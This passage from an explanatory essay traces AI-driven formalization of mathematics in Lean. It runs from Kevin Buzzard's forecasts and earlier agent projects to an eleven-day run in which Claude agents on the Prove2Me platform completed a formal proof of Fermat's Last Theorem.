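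Nothing in Buzzard's statements supports the assumption that reducing FLT to theorems from the 1980s is half of the work, but someone could easily have used it to arrive at ten years. The grant allows five years for the reduction, so on that assumption the theorems themselves would take another five, and a project that started in October 2024 would finish in 2034. Buzzard puts the two 1995 papers at around 150 pages and the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000, so by page count the papers are between 5% and 7.5% of the whole. At 150 pages every five years, the full proof would take 67 to 100 years.

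That second calculation is almost certainly too pessimistic. The early years of the project went largely into definitions that later work can reuse. Buzzard also hoped that other groups would take on Mazur's theorem and cyclic base change while he worked on modularity lifting, and these parts can be formalized in parallel. But the older theorems need difficult definitions of their own, including the Shimura varieties that the reduction avoids, and they contain most of the hard analysis that Buzzard chose his route to escape. Ten years looks possible if several well-staffed teams had started early, but optimistic for one funded project and a few dozen volunteers.

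The record supports a lower limit on the expected time. From 2023 onwards, Buzzard repeatedly doubted that five funded years would be enough for a complete proof, but he never said how many more it would need.

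## AI formalization before August 2026, and what was forecast for Fermat

When Buzzard wrote his grant proposal in 2023, he had good reason to plan for human labour. ChatGPT was beginning to write Python code, but the internet held billions of lines of Python and only millions of lines of Lean. There was also no "Rosetta stone", Buzzard's term in his April 2026 talk for a large collection of mathematical statements in ordinary language, each with a Lean translation. Training a model on such pairs is an obvious way to teach it to translate, so autoformalization seemed to lack the data it needed most.

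Autoformalization was still mostly an idea in November 2024, when Justin Asher published an essay arguing that mathematics needed an autoformalizer. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) calls this "a speculative position" for its time. When the 2024 essay appeared, the best AI systems solved about 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics.

In April 2026 there were still only millions of lines of Lean and no Rosetta stone, but Buzzard told his audience that "autoformalization is here". *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from early models, which translated single statements and proved competition problems but could not manage a large body of code, to general-purpose language models working as coding agents. These agents can search Mathlib, edit files, run Lean and read the error messages. The shortage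 of examples came to matter less, probably because an agent that writes a wrong proof finds out when it compiles the file and can keep trying until the kernel accepts one.

### Results up to July 2026

In 2025, the company Math Inc used a system called Gauss to formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. In March 2026 it finished a formal proof of the densest way to pack equal balls in 24 dimensions, a problem related to the Kepler conjecture. Maryna Viazovska had won a Fields Medal in 2022 for this result and the 8-dimensional case. Gauss turned 40 pages of research papers into 200,000 lines of Lean, and Buzzard understood that it took a week. But Gloeckle and colleagues point out that human experts had set up the project and done the early development. Math Inc did not disclose how much computation it used.

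In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had written 130,000 lines of code in two weeks while formalizing the opening chapters of a standard topology textbook. The agent reached the first theorems in the book that take substantial work to prove.

The best documented result of the spring came from Gloeckle and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, who formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics by Darij Grinberg in one week. The book has more than 500 pages, though Buzzard's talk gave 700. About 30,000 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, worked on a shared codebase. Some wrote the book's definitions and theorems in Lean, with `sorry` as a placeholder for each proof, and others replaced the placeholders with proofs. For each change, one reviewer agent checked that the statements matched the book and another checked the quality of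 the code. Only about 3,300 of the agents got a change accepted. The finished code has 130,000 lines and covers all 340 theorems and definitions the team had targeted.

The agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $100,000, or $200 per page, and think that human experts might have cost as much in salaries. About half of the reading was wasted on agents that the system dropped when it restarted, so they expected to cut the cost by a factor of three to ten without a better model. They gave the agents little help and did not study the proofs, but they adjusted the agents' instructions and roles a handful of times. They also stopped the run a few times to have separate agents report on what was blocking progress.

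Many of the same researchers followed this in May with *Formalizing mathematics at scale*, with Ahmad Rammal as first author. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a library that covers dozens of textbooks, and say such projects use tens of thousands of agents and have five-figure budgets.

Smaller groups were getting results too. In March, a Beijing group called Archon formalized AI-written answers to two questions from First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Between mid-June and the end of July, contributors completed several projects on Prove2Me, the open platform that the Claude agents would use in August. Each contributor used a handful of agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions.

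| Project | Source text | Lines of code | Time | Agents and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology (Urban) | opening chapters of a textbook | 130,000 | two weeks | one agent |
| Sphere packing (Math Inc) | 40 pages of research papers | 200,000 | one week | undisclosed |
| Algebraic combinatorics (Gloeckle and colleagues) | textbook of more than 500 pages | 130,000 | one week | 30,000 agents, about $100,000 |
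| Two First Proof questions (Archon) | AI-written proofs | 12,000 | 4 days | $2,000 |
| Exact matrix completion (Prove2Me) | 56-page paper | 81,000 | 16 days | 9 agents, $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (Prove2Me) | 3 pages of lecture notes | 55,000 | 8 days | 3 agents, $400 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (Prove2Me) | textbook | 151,000 | 13 days | 6 agents, $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (Prove2Me) | textbook | 17,000 | 7 days | 4 agents, $200 |

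The costs in the last column are hard to compare. The Prove2Me figures count only $200 for each human contributor, roughly the price of a month's subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and don't measure the computation used. Those contributors also had newer models than Gloeckle's team. Chen and colleagues, who built the platform, say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the platform.

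Lines of code are not a much better measure. The combinatorics textbook took about 260 lines per page, the matrix completion paper 1,400, the sphere packing papers 5,000 and the three pages of lecture notes 18,000. Verbose code may explain some of the difference, but research papers also skip more steps than textbooks, and a short text can rely on a lot of theory that the library lacks and the agents have to supply. Page counts were a poor guide to how much work human teams would need to do, and they seem to be at least as poor a guide for AI.

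There is also some doubt about what the agents proved, because the kernel cannot check whether a formalized theorem matches the one in the book. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their originals. Gloeckle's team checked the key statements by hand and acknowledged that others might be wrong. Prove2Me asks the person who proposes a project to confirm the goal, definitions and main intermediate results one at a time, and leaves everything else to the agents.

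### Buzzard's argument about definitions

Buzzard gave his talk at a workshop in Exeter on 8 April 2026, a week after Gloeckle and colleagues released their paper. He started with the optimistic case. A full proof of FLT is 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, and Meta had just formalized a textbook in a week. So, he said, he could spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise, come home in 2028, formalize all of FLT with the tools then available, and claim to have delivered far more than he had promised.

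Even with the paper's page count, formalizing FLT at 500 pages a week and $200 a page would take four to six weeks and cost $400,000 to $600,000, which is less than Buzzard's grant.

Buzzard thought the arithmetic was misleading because the AI projects had chosen their targets carefully. The companies behind them had to show that their software worked. Investors had put a lot of money into the field by then, and Asher reports that one company, Axiom, raised $200 million in March 2026. The companies picked theorems that looked impressive and were within reach, as human formalizers had done with the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Nobody could yet expect an AI system to formalize an arbitrary 700-page textbook.

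He thought the chosen targets were feasible because in each case Mathlib either already had the definitions or made them easy to write. He went through the recent successes one by one. The prime number theorem is about whole numbers, and one can explain it to a schoolchild. The First Proof questions that AI systems had formalized were about polynomials, graphs and matrices. Sphere packing needs a notion of volume in 24 dimensions, which Mathlib has, and the Leech lattice, which one can define by listing 24 vectors. He said the definitions in Grinberg's book take one or two lines of Lean each.

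FLT needs very different objects. Buzzard's examples included automorphic forms, Shimura varieties and their canonical models, L² cohomology, and the construction that turns an algebraic variety over the complex numbers into a geometric space on which one can do calculus. Mathlib had none of these. To show how much the effort behind a definition can vary, he compared the natural numbers, whose definition takes a couple of lines, with Riemannian manifolds (curved spaces with a notion of distance), whose definition took many months of thought, experiment and review.

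As an experiment, he had also asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, which his project needs, and it got the definition wrong. He complained, and the second attempt was less wrong. The third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. The day before the talk, someone had asked him how to make an AI do his part of that exchange.

The exchange shows why a definition may be harder for an agent than a proof. A wrong definition usually compiles, so the agent gets no sign of the error unless someone who knows the mathematics reads the definition, as Buzzard was doing.

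Gloeckle and colleagues had run into the same difficulty, although Buzzard did not mention it. Their textbook takes five pages to define the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging the numbers in a table, and to show that the result is a table of the right kind. The agents wrote two versions of the definition for different chapters, and both were wrong. They still proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong versions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem back to the definition. The team calls this the most challenging part of the project.

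This supports Buzzard's argument but also suggests a limit to it. The broken definition was discovered because some of the lemmas that the book needs were false for it. A long proof with a fixed goal tests its definitions in this way. Somebody who only wants a proof of FLT can use any definition that works, however ugly. Buzzard had a higher standard, because he wanted idiomatic definitions that could go into Mathlib and support other people's work.

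He ended with two challenges for anyone who believed that autoformalization would completely solve FLT:

- **Prove Mazur's theorem.** Mathlib could already state the theorem, but the proof, a 150-page paper from 1977, needs integral models of modular curves, which are versions of these curves that still make sense modulo a prime.
- **Define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties.** Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, and PEL stands for the extra structure they carry here. Each point of the moduli space represents one such variety. The challenge was to construct the space as an algebraic variety over a number field, together with the universal family that contains all the varieties it classifies. Buzzard expected this one definition to be "extremely hard-won", and any proof of FLT would then have to prove hard theorems about it.

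Claude's August proof of FLT only partly met Buzzard's challenge about Mazur's theorem. According to Xena, the proof contains enough of Mazur's argument to handle Frey curves when p is at least 17, but it does not prove the full theorem.

### What others expected in the spring

In April, Buzzard said he could not "really see a path" to a full proof by 2029. He said that AI could not yet formalize the definitions involved and that this would change, but he did not know when.

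According to Buzzard, Math Inc planned to formalize all of FLT, and one of its employees had tweeted about it. He replied in his talk, "I reserve the right to stop laughing later, but not just yet." The plan would need all the definitions from the 1980s that his own project avoids. He also predicted that AI optimists would say the whole thing would be done within a year, and it was done more than seven months before that year was up.

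Their case rested on the speed and price of the recent projects, and on the expectation that both would improve. Gloeckle and colleagues argued along similar lines but gave no date for FLT. They rejected the idea that choosing an accessible textbook made the task easier. They proposed that AI systems work through the textbook literature in order, so that each book's prerequisites would already be in the library. Definitions would then no longer be a special obstacle. But they estimated that this would take 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks, which at $100,000 each would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Even with the savings they hoped for, this would be a slow and expensive way to reach Wiles's proof.

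Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne who also knew the tools, was similarly cautious to Buzzard. In early April 2026, he and Julia Kempe finished an AI-assisted formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, which is about the smoothness of solutions to differential equations. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, recalls that he did not expect to be formalizing his own research papers by the end of the year. By early October he had formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours.

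Other researchers shared Buzzard's concern about missing theory. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (June 2026) observed that most AI formalizations had covered mathematics already well represented in Mathlib. It was "far less clear", the paper said, how agents would perform when they had to build the theory from scratch, so it tested an agent on a textbook from a field that Mathlib barely covers.

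Later evidence suggests that Buzzard identified the difficulty correctly. Cabannes (2026), in *AutoformBench*, tested leading models that autumn on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, which required the models to write the missing definitions and lemmas themselves. Their success depended more on how well they could do this than on the area of mathematics. This work was still a bottleneck after the Claude run, though by then clearly not an insurmountable one.

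Manifold also had a prediction market, *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?*, which stood at 11% in March 2026 and 9% in May. It is of limited use because traders bet play money, and only a few hundred units of it had changed hands.

The market's rules were also stricter than its title, because it resolves to yes only if the proof is merged into Mathlib by 31 December 2026. One trader asked whether a correct proof might exist without being merged. Buzzard replied on Manifold that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially". Mathlib's maintainers are fussier about code than he is, and they usually add the basic facts from a big project but not its main theorem. The market's creator acknowledged the mismatch but kept the rule to be fair to people who had already bet.

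A price of 9% therefore meant that traders saw about a one-in-eleven chance of a proof and a merge in the same year. They may have thought a proof alone was quite a bit more likely, but the price doesn't show how much more. The market could still resolve to no even though the proof exists.

### Buzzard's change of mind

Buzzard's view of what was possible changed within three months of the Exeter talk, as he described in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), posted on 20 July. His account begins on 20 May, when ChatGPT disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof uses a theorem about number fields that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s.

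Less than a week later, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the whole ChatGPT paper. He and his postdoc Thomas Browning looked at the code and found that it proved exactly what the paper did, that the 1960s theorem implies the counterexample, but assumed the theorem itself. The theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory.

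This is the same division of labour as in the Imperial project, and some builders of AI systems recommended it as a general rule. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, argues that a formalization should take results from earlier papers as axioms, each linked to its citation.

On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had removed the assumption by steering the company's new model Sol to a complete formalization of the counterexample. The formalization relied only on the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, compared with the 2.3 million lines Mathlib had after nine years.

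Buzzard ran the code in isolation on his own machine, since a Lean file from an untrusted source can contain harmful commands. He found that it proved hard theorems of global class field theory. In 2022 he had listed results from class field theory among those a human project would have to assume, and in 2025 he had helped run a summer school on formalizing the subject. A year later, people had nearly finished the local case, which concerns one prime at a time, but the global case had "seemed like a fantasy". Now a model had covered a good part of the global case while working toward a different goal. The code was "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". According to Xena, this was perhaps the moment when "the penny really dropped" and he saw that large AI-generated developments of mathematics were inevitable.

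That was stronger evidence than any of the results he had discussed in April. Sol had worked in an area where much of the theory was missing from Mathlib, and had built what was missing. It had not worked on the geometric objects on his April list, such as Shimura varieties, so an informed sceptic could still have doubted that a formal proof of FLT was close.

By then Buzzard had arranged to try AI on his own project. From 6 to 10 July he held a workshop in London on formalizing FLT. The company Logos Research paid for it, and had proposed using AI to formalize the prerequisites he needed and perhaps some of the main ideas of the proof.

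Buzzard chose finite flat group schemes as a test. These are geometric versions of finite groups, and the proof uses them to describe how a representation behaves at the prime p. He had ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Fable write an exposition in ordinary language, based on some classic papers on the subject. He read it through and passed it to Logos the day before the workshop. On the first day, Logos reported that one of the claims was false and produced an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake. He was struck that Logos had proved the argument wrong, rather than merely failing to follow it.

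The day after the workshop, another mathematician told Buzzard that Sol had answered Alexander Grothendieck's 60-year-old question about group schemes by finding one of order 4 in which combining an element with itself four times does not always give the identity. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation because an AI had written it, and asked for a Lean proof instead. Four hours later, Fable had produced a 1,076-line proof. Buzzard checked in less than five minutes that it compiled and that its statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

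The last check was quick because stating the counterexample needed no new definitions, which fits what he had said in April about where AI did well. The class field theory in Alexeev's code is better evidence that AI formalization had advanced.

Even after July, Buzzard does not seem to have expected FLT to be formalized that summer. In August he was at a music festival in Wales with poor phone reception when he noticed an email titled "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem" from someone he had never heard of, and he assumed the sender was a crank. A week later, while working through nearly a thousand unread messages, he found out that the email was from Anthropic.

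## The eleven-day run: how the agents worked and what they proved

The run behind that email began in the early hours of 7 August 2026, after earlier attempts had failed. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia University's business school, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on FLT. Anthropic reports that the agents in the first attempts did well for a while, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory that Peng belongs to, says they also repeated one another's work.

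Excluding generated boilerplate, the finished proof is roughly 700,000 lines long, almost a third of the length of Mathlib, and about 7% of it comes from the earlier attempts. Anthropic doesn't say how long those attempts took or how much computation they used. The eleven days cover only the successful run, which could draw on the code they left.

### How Prove2Me divided the work

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious way to divide a large Lean proof among agents breaks down. In that approach, all the statements go into one set of files, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the agents fill the gaps. First, whenever an agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Second, agents editing the same files interfere with one another, so something has to merge their changes in order, and in large projects the queue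 of changes waiting to be merged becomes the bottleneck.

Prove2Me stores each theorem as its own card. A card holds the statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`, along with the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can edit a card after the platform accepts it. A proof goes in a separate file, which must contain a theorem named `solution` whose statement exactly matches the card's. An agent that thinks a card is false can submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation.

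A proof may rely on other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. It has no `sorry` of its own, and it shows that the target follows from the cards it imports. Each unproved card becomes a task that another agent can work on without downloading or compiling the theorem above it. Once all of these cards have proofs, the platform marks the target as proved too. Because cards never change, a proof-sketch stays valid whatever the other agents do.

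Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang settled in 2019 by proving a statement about cubes in n dimensions. Such a cube has 2ⁿ corners, and each corner has n neighbours. Choose any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half. Huang's theorem says that some chosen corner has at least √n neighbours among the chosen ones. On a square, for example, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others. (Two opposite corners of a square are not neighbours at all, so half the corners would not be enough.)

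The proof-sketch for this theorem imports four cards:

1. **The eigenvalues of a matrix.** Start with the 2×2 matrix A₁ that has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Build Aₙ from four blocks, with Aₙ₋₁ and the identity matrix in the top row, and the identity matrix and −Aₙ₋₁ in the bottom row. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some vector. Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n.
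2. **The link to the cube.** If one ignores the signs, Aₙ has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring corners and a 0 for every other pair.
3. **Cauchy's interlace theorem.** Delete k rows and the matching k columns from a symmetric matrix. The largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)-th largest eigenvalue of the original.
4. **A bound on neighbours.** Take a symmetric matrix whose entries are 1 or −1 for neighbouring vertices of a graph and 0 for all other pairs. Some vertex has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

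To combine the four cards, we keep only the rows and columns of Aₙ for the chosen corners. This deletes 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows, so by the third card the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ, which is √n by the first card. The second and fourth cards then give a chosen corner with at least √n chosen neighbours. Four agents could prove the cards at the same time, and anyone who needs Cauchy's theorem later can import it.

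In the same project, one agent posted a proof sketch that relied on the card `gotsman_linial`, whose statement a second agent disproved. The first agent then posted a new card, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch of the proof.

In the FLT run, the links between cards formed a graph with the goal at the top. Agents used this graph to choose their next task, and Anthropic found it particularly helpful when agents' memory degraded. An agent that had lost its place could look up which statements were still open. The plain-language descriptions made the cards searchable, and the platform's instructions tell agents to search for an existing theorem before posting a new one.

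Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me. DAPLab concludes from this that an agent's environment matters "as much as the models themselves". DAPLab's own members built Prove2Me, and neither account makes clear whether the failed attempts used the same model. The change from failure to success is good evidence that coordination was a serious obstacle, but it can't show how a weaker model would have done on the same platform.

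### What went into the run

Dozens of Claude agents took part, running on a general-purpose research model that Anthropic had not released and describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about six billion output tokens, around eleven times as many as Gloeckle and colleagues' agents wrote for the combinatorics textbook. They averaged about 200,000 tokens for each theorem proved, roughly the length of a long novel. Much of that text would have been planning, reviewing and failed attempts.

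People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. The agents wrote the definitions and the main intermediate results and checked them among themselves. On other Prove2Me projects, a person has to approve these. Leaving the checking to the agents was less risky than it would be for most theorems, because the statement of FLT is elementary.

During the run, people occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's remarks: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". (The Jacobian is a group constructed from a curve, and much of the proof takes place in Jacobians of modular curves.) Such remarks steer effort, and a well-timed one might have saved a day or more, but they contain no hint about how to prove anything.

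The agents drew on a great deal of earlier human mathematics. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof, which is 154 pages long. The opening reduction follows the Imperial project's blueprint, and 106 of the finished files adapt code from that project and from an earlier formalization of FLT for certain exponents. The agents also seem to have worked from memory of the literature at least some of the time, since the excerpts from their reasoning in Anthropic's account of the run contain many half-remembered lemma numbers followed by question marks.

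### How the agents checked one another's statements

The kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement, but an agent can still post a false statement as a card and build proof-sketches on it. This can't make the final theorem wrong, because the card will never be proved, but it can waste a lot of time, because no proof that depends on the card can be completed. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early.

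One false lemma went undetected until the evening of 17 August, about an hour and a half before the run ended. It concerned maps into an abelian variety, where points can be added as on an elliptic curve. According to the lemma, two such maps f and g must be equal if r·f(x) = r·g(x) for some whole number r and every x. A reviewing agent had approved it, reasoning that the r could be cancelled.

Another agent objected. An abelian variety contains nonzero points P for which rP = 0. If f(x) = g(x) + P, then r·f(x) = r·g(x), even though f and g differ. The cancellation would have been valid for maps that respect addition, but the lemma also allowed maps that shift every point by P. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found that it had cancelled on the wrong side, and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had made the same kind of mistake in its own work and noticed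 it unaided.

That morning, a different false lemma had also passed one review. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about, before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. On 15 August, agents found a false statement at 10:10 am, corrected it, and proved the whole branch above it by 12:54 pm.

The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the statements, so one might expect them to miss the same mistakes. A reviewer did miss the mistake in each of the two lemmas from 17 August. Another agent caught each mistake by looking for a concrete example, which is probably the best defence for a group of near-identical reviewers.

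### From the Taylor–Wiles primes to Mazur's theorem

The agents did not work through the proof from beginning to end. They proved the 3–5 switch on the second day, for instance, although it depends in the final argument on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which took until the last. Anthropic's record gives these milestones, with times in US Eastern time:

| Date | Result | Case proved |
|---|---|---|
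| 7 August | Taylor–Wiles primes | the existence result that the modularity argument needs |
| 8 August | Mazur's torsion theorem, order 19 | points of order 19 |
| 8 August | 3–5 switch | the form needed for the Frey curve |
| 11 August | Mazur's theorem | the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible |
| 14 August | Ribet's level switch | the central step, with other parts of level lowering still open |
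| 17 August, 11:05 am | Langlands–Tunnell theorem | the Frey curve's mod 3 representation, when it is irreducible |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | Ribet's level lowering, modularity lifting and FLT | the first two in the cases that FLT needs |

Taylor–Wiles primes are auxiliary primes used to prove that R = T. Wiles and Taylor relaxed the conditions on representations at these primes, which enlarged both rings in a way they could control and compare. Each prime must leave remainder 1 when divided by a high power of p and meet a condition on the mod p representation. The agents showed that enough such primes exist, using a density theorem of Frobenius that they also proved that day.

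On 11 August an agent reviewing this part of the argument tried to recall why the prime 5 needs special care. The proof requires a certain cohomology group to be zero, and the agent remembered that a closely related group is not zero for matrices modulo 5. It then worked out that this does not affect the proof. A problem could arise only if the group of permutations of five objects, or its subgroup of even permutations, had a cyclic quotient of order 4, and neither does.

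The first part of Mazur's work to close was the case of points of order 19. An elliptic curve over the rationals with a rational point of order 19 gives a rational solution of a fixed equation in two unknowns. An explicit formula turns each such solution into a rational point on the elliptic curve

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

That curve has only three rational points, (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity, so few possibilities remain. The agent that reviewed the Lean statements expanded the formula by hand and confirmed that both sides equal 90 at the two finite points.

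The general argument was much harder. Suppose the Frey curve's mod p representation is reducible. Then either the curve or a quotient of it has a rational point of order p, because the curve is semistable. This gives a rational point on the modular curve X₀(p), whose points represent elliptic curves with a chosen subgroup of order p. X₀(p) also has two points called cusps, which represent degenerate curves. The rational point coincides with one cusp modulo 3 and with the other modulo a different prime.

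Mazur then moved the problem into the Eisenstein quotient, a quotient of the Jacobian of X₀(p), and proved that it has only finitely many rational points. Together with the behaviour at the two primes, this implies that the difference between the cusps is zero in the quotient. But the order of that difference is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 17 the fraction is 4/3, so the difference has order 4 and is not zero, which means the assumption was wrong.

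This argument works for p = 11 and for every prime from 17 upwards. For p = 5, 7 and 13, the fraction is 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so its numerator is 1 and there is no contradiction. Xena explains that these exponents cause no trouble for the final theorem because Alex Best, Chris Birkbeck and others had already formalized FLT for the odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for regular primes in the nineteenth century.

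The platform marked the irreducibility result as proved at about 9:40 pm on 11 August, and within minutes three agents noted that the finiteness theorem behind it was done. Five hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, an agent read through the proof to work out which of Mazur's arguments it followed. It followed the one in his 1977 paper on torsion points, though the agent thought people usually cite his 1978 paper for Frey curves. Because the proof was spread over thousands of cards, presumably no agent had needed to know which argument it followed while writing it.

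### Ribet's theorem and the use of special cases

An episode on 10 August shows how much work the agents could save by restricting themselves to special cases. The modularity argument needs a prime whose exponent in the curve's discriminant is not divisible by p. One agent had stated a lemma that every suitable semistable curve has such a prime, and had estimated that proving it would take days. The agent that checked the estimate saw that the lemma was far harder, because in general the proof needs Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the agents' plan listed as months of work.

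For the Frey curve, however, the prime 2 is enough. The discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of p. An odd prime p does not divide 8, so it does not divide the exponent. FLT needs only the Frey curve, so this one line of arithmetic is sufficient, although the general statement requires one of the deepest theorems in the proof.

The finished code contains many restrictions of this kind. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the published papers, and found that some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves and that others use different definitions from the papers. In an assessment Anthropic requested two weeks after the run, Claude noted that the code defines "modular" and "semistable" for a chosen equation of a curve. A mathematician would define them for the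 curve itself. Neither choice weakens the proof of FLT, but a number theorist who wants Ribet's theorem for another purpose will not find the usual version in the code.

The agents still had to prove Ribet's theorem for the Frey curve's representation. Ribet's proof replaces one prime in the level with another by comparing modular curves with similar curves that come from quaternion algebras. The agents proved this central switching step on 14 August. While checking a test case that morning, one agent misremembered the class number of a quaternion algebra attached to the prime 11 as 1. The class number counts the algebra's essentially different ideals. A standard formula says that the reciprocals of the sizes of certain symmetry groups, one for each class, add up to 5/12. No single reciprocal equals 5/12, so the agent reconsidered and arrived at 2, which fits because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

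Ribet's argument also led the agents into geometry over the p-adic numbers. In the early hours of 15 August, one of them needed to show that if a function on a ring-shaped region is unchanged by a group of n symmetries, then n divides the function's degree. It saw a short proof in which subtracting a suitable constant makes the number of zeros on a circle equal the degree. The symmetries move the zeros around in groups of n, so n divides the total. But nobody had yet proved on the platform that the zeros could be counted this way, so the agent went back to its original plan.

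By the end of that day the agents had also completed all sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which relates the coefficients of modular forms to the arithmetic of modular curves modulo a prime. The result still depended on one open theorem. That evening a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors, and the agent working on it found that Mathlib uses the name Gamma for both a classical function and a family of matrix groups.

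### The analysis behind Langlands–Tunnell

Buzzard had not felt able to supervise work on Langlands's harmonic analysis. The agents needed only its result for the Frey curve's mod 3 representation, but they still had to develop much of the theory of automorphic forms.

On 11 August, for example, an agent was working on a statement that a certain space V of functions is finite-dimensional. It had argued that an operator on these functions was compact, a strong condition that would also be useful elsewhere. Then it saw that a shorter argument of Roger Godement's was enough. Write ‖φ‖ for the square root of the integral of |φ|² over a region D of finite volume. Every function φ in V satisfies

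|φ(x)| ≤ C‖φ‖ at every point x of D,

for a fixed constant C. Now take d functions φ₁, …, φ_d in V that are orthonormal, meaning that each has ‖φ‖ = 1 and they are perpendicular to one another. Fix a point x and add the functions together, giving each φᵢ the complex conjugate of φᵢ(x) as its coefficient. Let S be the value of this sum at x, which is |φ₁(x)|² + … + |φ_d(x)|². The sum has norm √S, so the bound gives S ≤ C√S, and therefore S ≤ C². Integrating over D turns the left side into d and the right side into C² times the volume of D. The space V can't have more dimensions than that.

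The hardest remaining pieces took until the final weekend. The last was the cuspidal case, whose proof the platform accepted at 11:05 am on 17 August. That completed the Langlands–Tunnell result, eleven hours before FLT was proved.

### The agents' own forecasts

The agents kept a shared plan and estimated roughly how long each unfinished part would take, as human project leaders do. Their estimates for the largest parts were far too long.

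| When | Work remaining | Estimate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August, late evening | Ribet's level lowering | "months" | 7 days |
| 11 August, morning | rest of Mazur's argument | "1–3 weeks" | the same day |
| 11 August, about 3:30 pm | rest of Mazur's argument | "days to ≈a week" | about 6 hours |
| 16 August, noon | a step of Langlands–Tunnell at ramified primes | "weeks" | 2 hours 16 minutes |

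The agents' morning estimate for Mazur's theorem was at least ten times too long, and their estimate for the ramified-prime step was at least a hundred times too long. They made both estimates during the run, when they had a record of every theorem they had proved so far. They revised the Mazur estimate that afternoon, but it was still far off.

The agent that completed the ramified-prime step wrote a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try. The agent said the work went quickly mostly because a proof from the previous Friday "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". That evening, another statement, about the coefficients of modular forms, also turned out to need less new work. An agent had been treating it as a fairly large job until a reviewer suggested that it followed in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform.

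In both cases the estimate seems to have reflected how hard the result would be to prove from scratch. By then the agents had proved many thousands of theorems, and it was difficult to tell in advance which would help. The models may also have drawn their sense of how long formalization takes from accounts of human projects, though nothing in the excerpts confirms this.

Some estimates were too short. The lemma that needed Ribet's theorem had been labelled "days", and on 16 August an agent set aside a statement that had turned out to need serious analysis. Anthropic published only selected excerpts, mostly chosen by Claude for being important or notable. They probably overrepresent dramatic surprises, so readers can't tell from them how far off a typical estimate was. But the agents badly overestimated the time needed for Mazur's and Ribet's theorems, which were two of the largest parts of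 the job.

### The last day

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, passed 10,000 on the sixth, and reached about 30,300 on the eleventh. The final proof uses 29,511 of these. The agents therefore proved roughly 4,000 theorems a day in the second half of the run, about twice the earlier rate. A growing stock of reusable results may explain part of the increase, as may a change in the mix of work, since theorems on the platform vary enormously in size.

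On the evening of 17 August, FLT, Ribet's level lowering and the modularity lifting theorem were still open. At 10:00 pm the platform accepted a proof of the last unproved card beneath them. Every proof-sketch between that card and the goal was already in place, so the change passed upwards automatically, and within seconds all three theorems had the status "Proved". The agents had proved many of the pieces days before, so these finish times are a poor guide to when they worked on each theorem.

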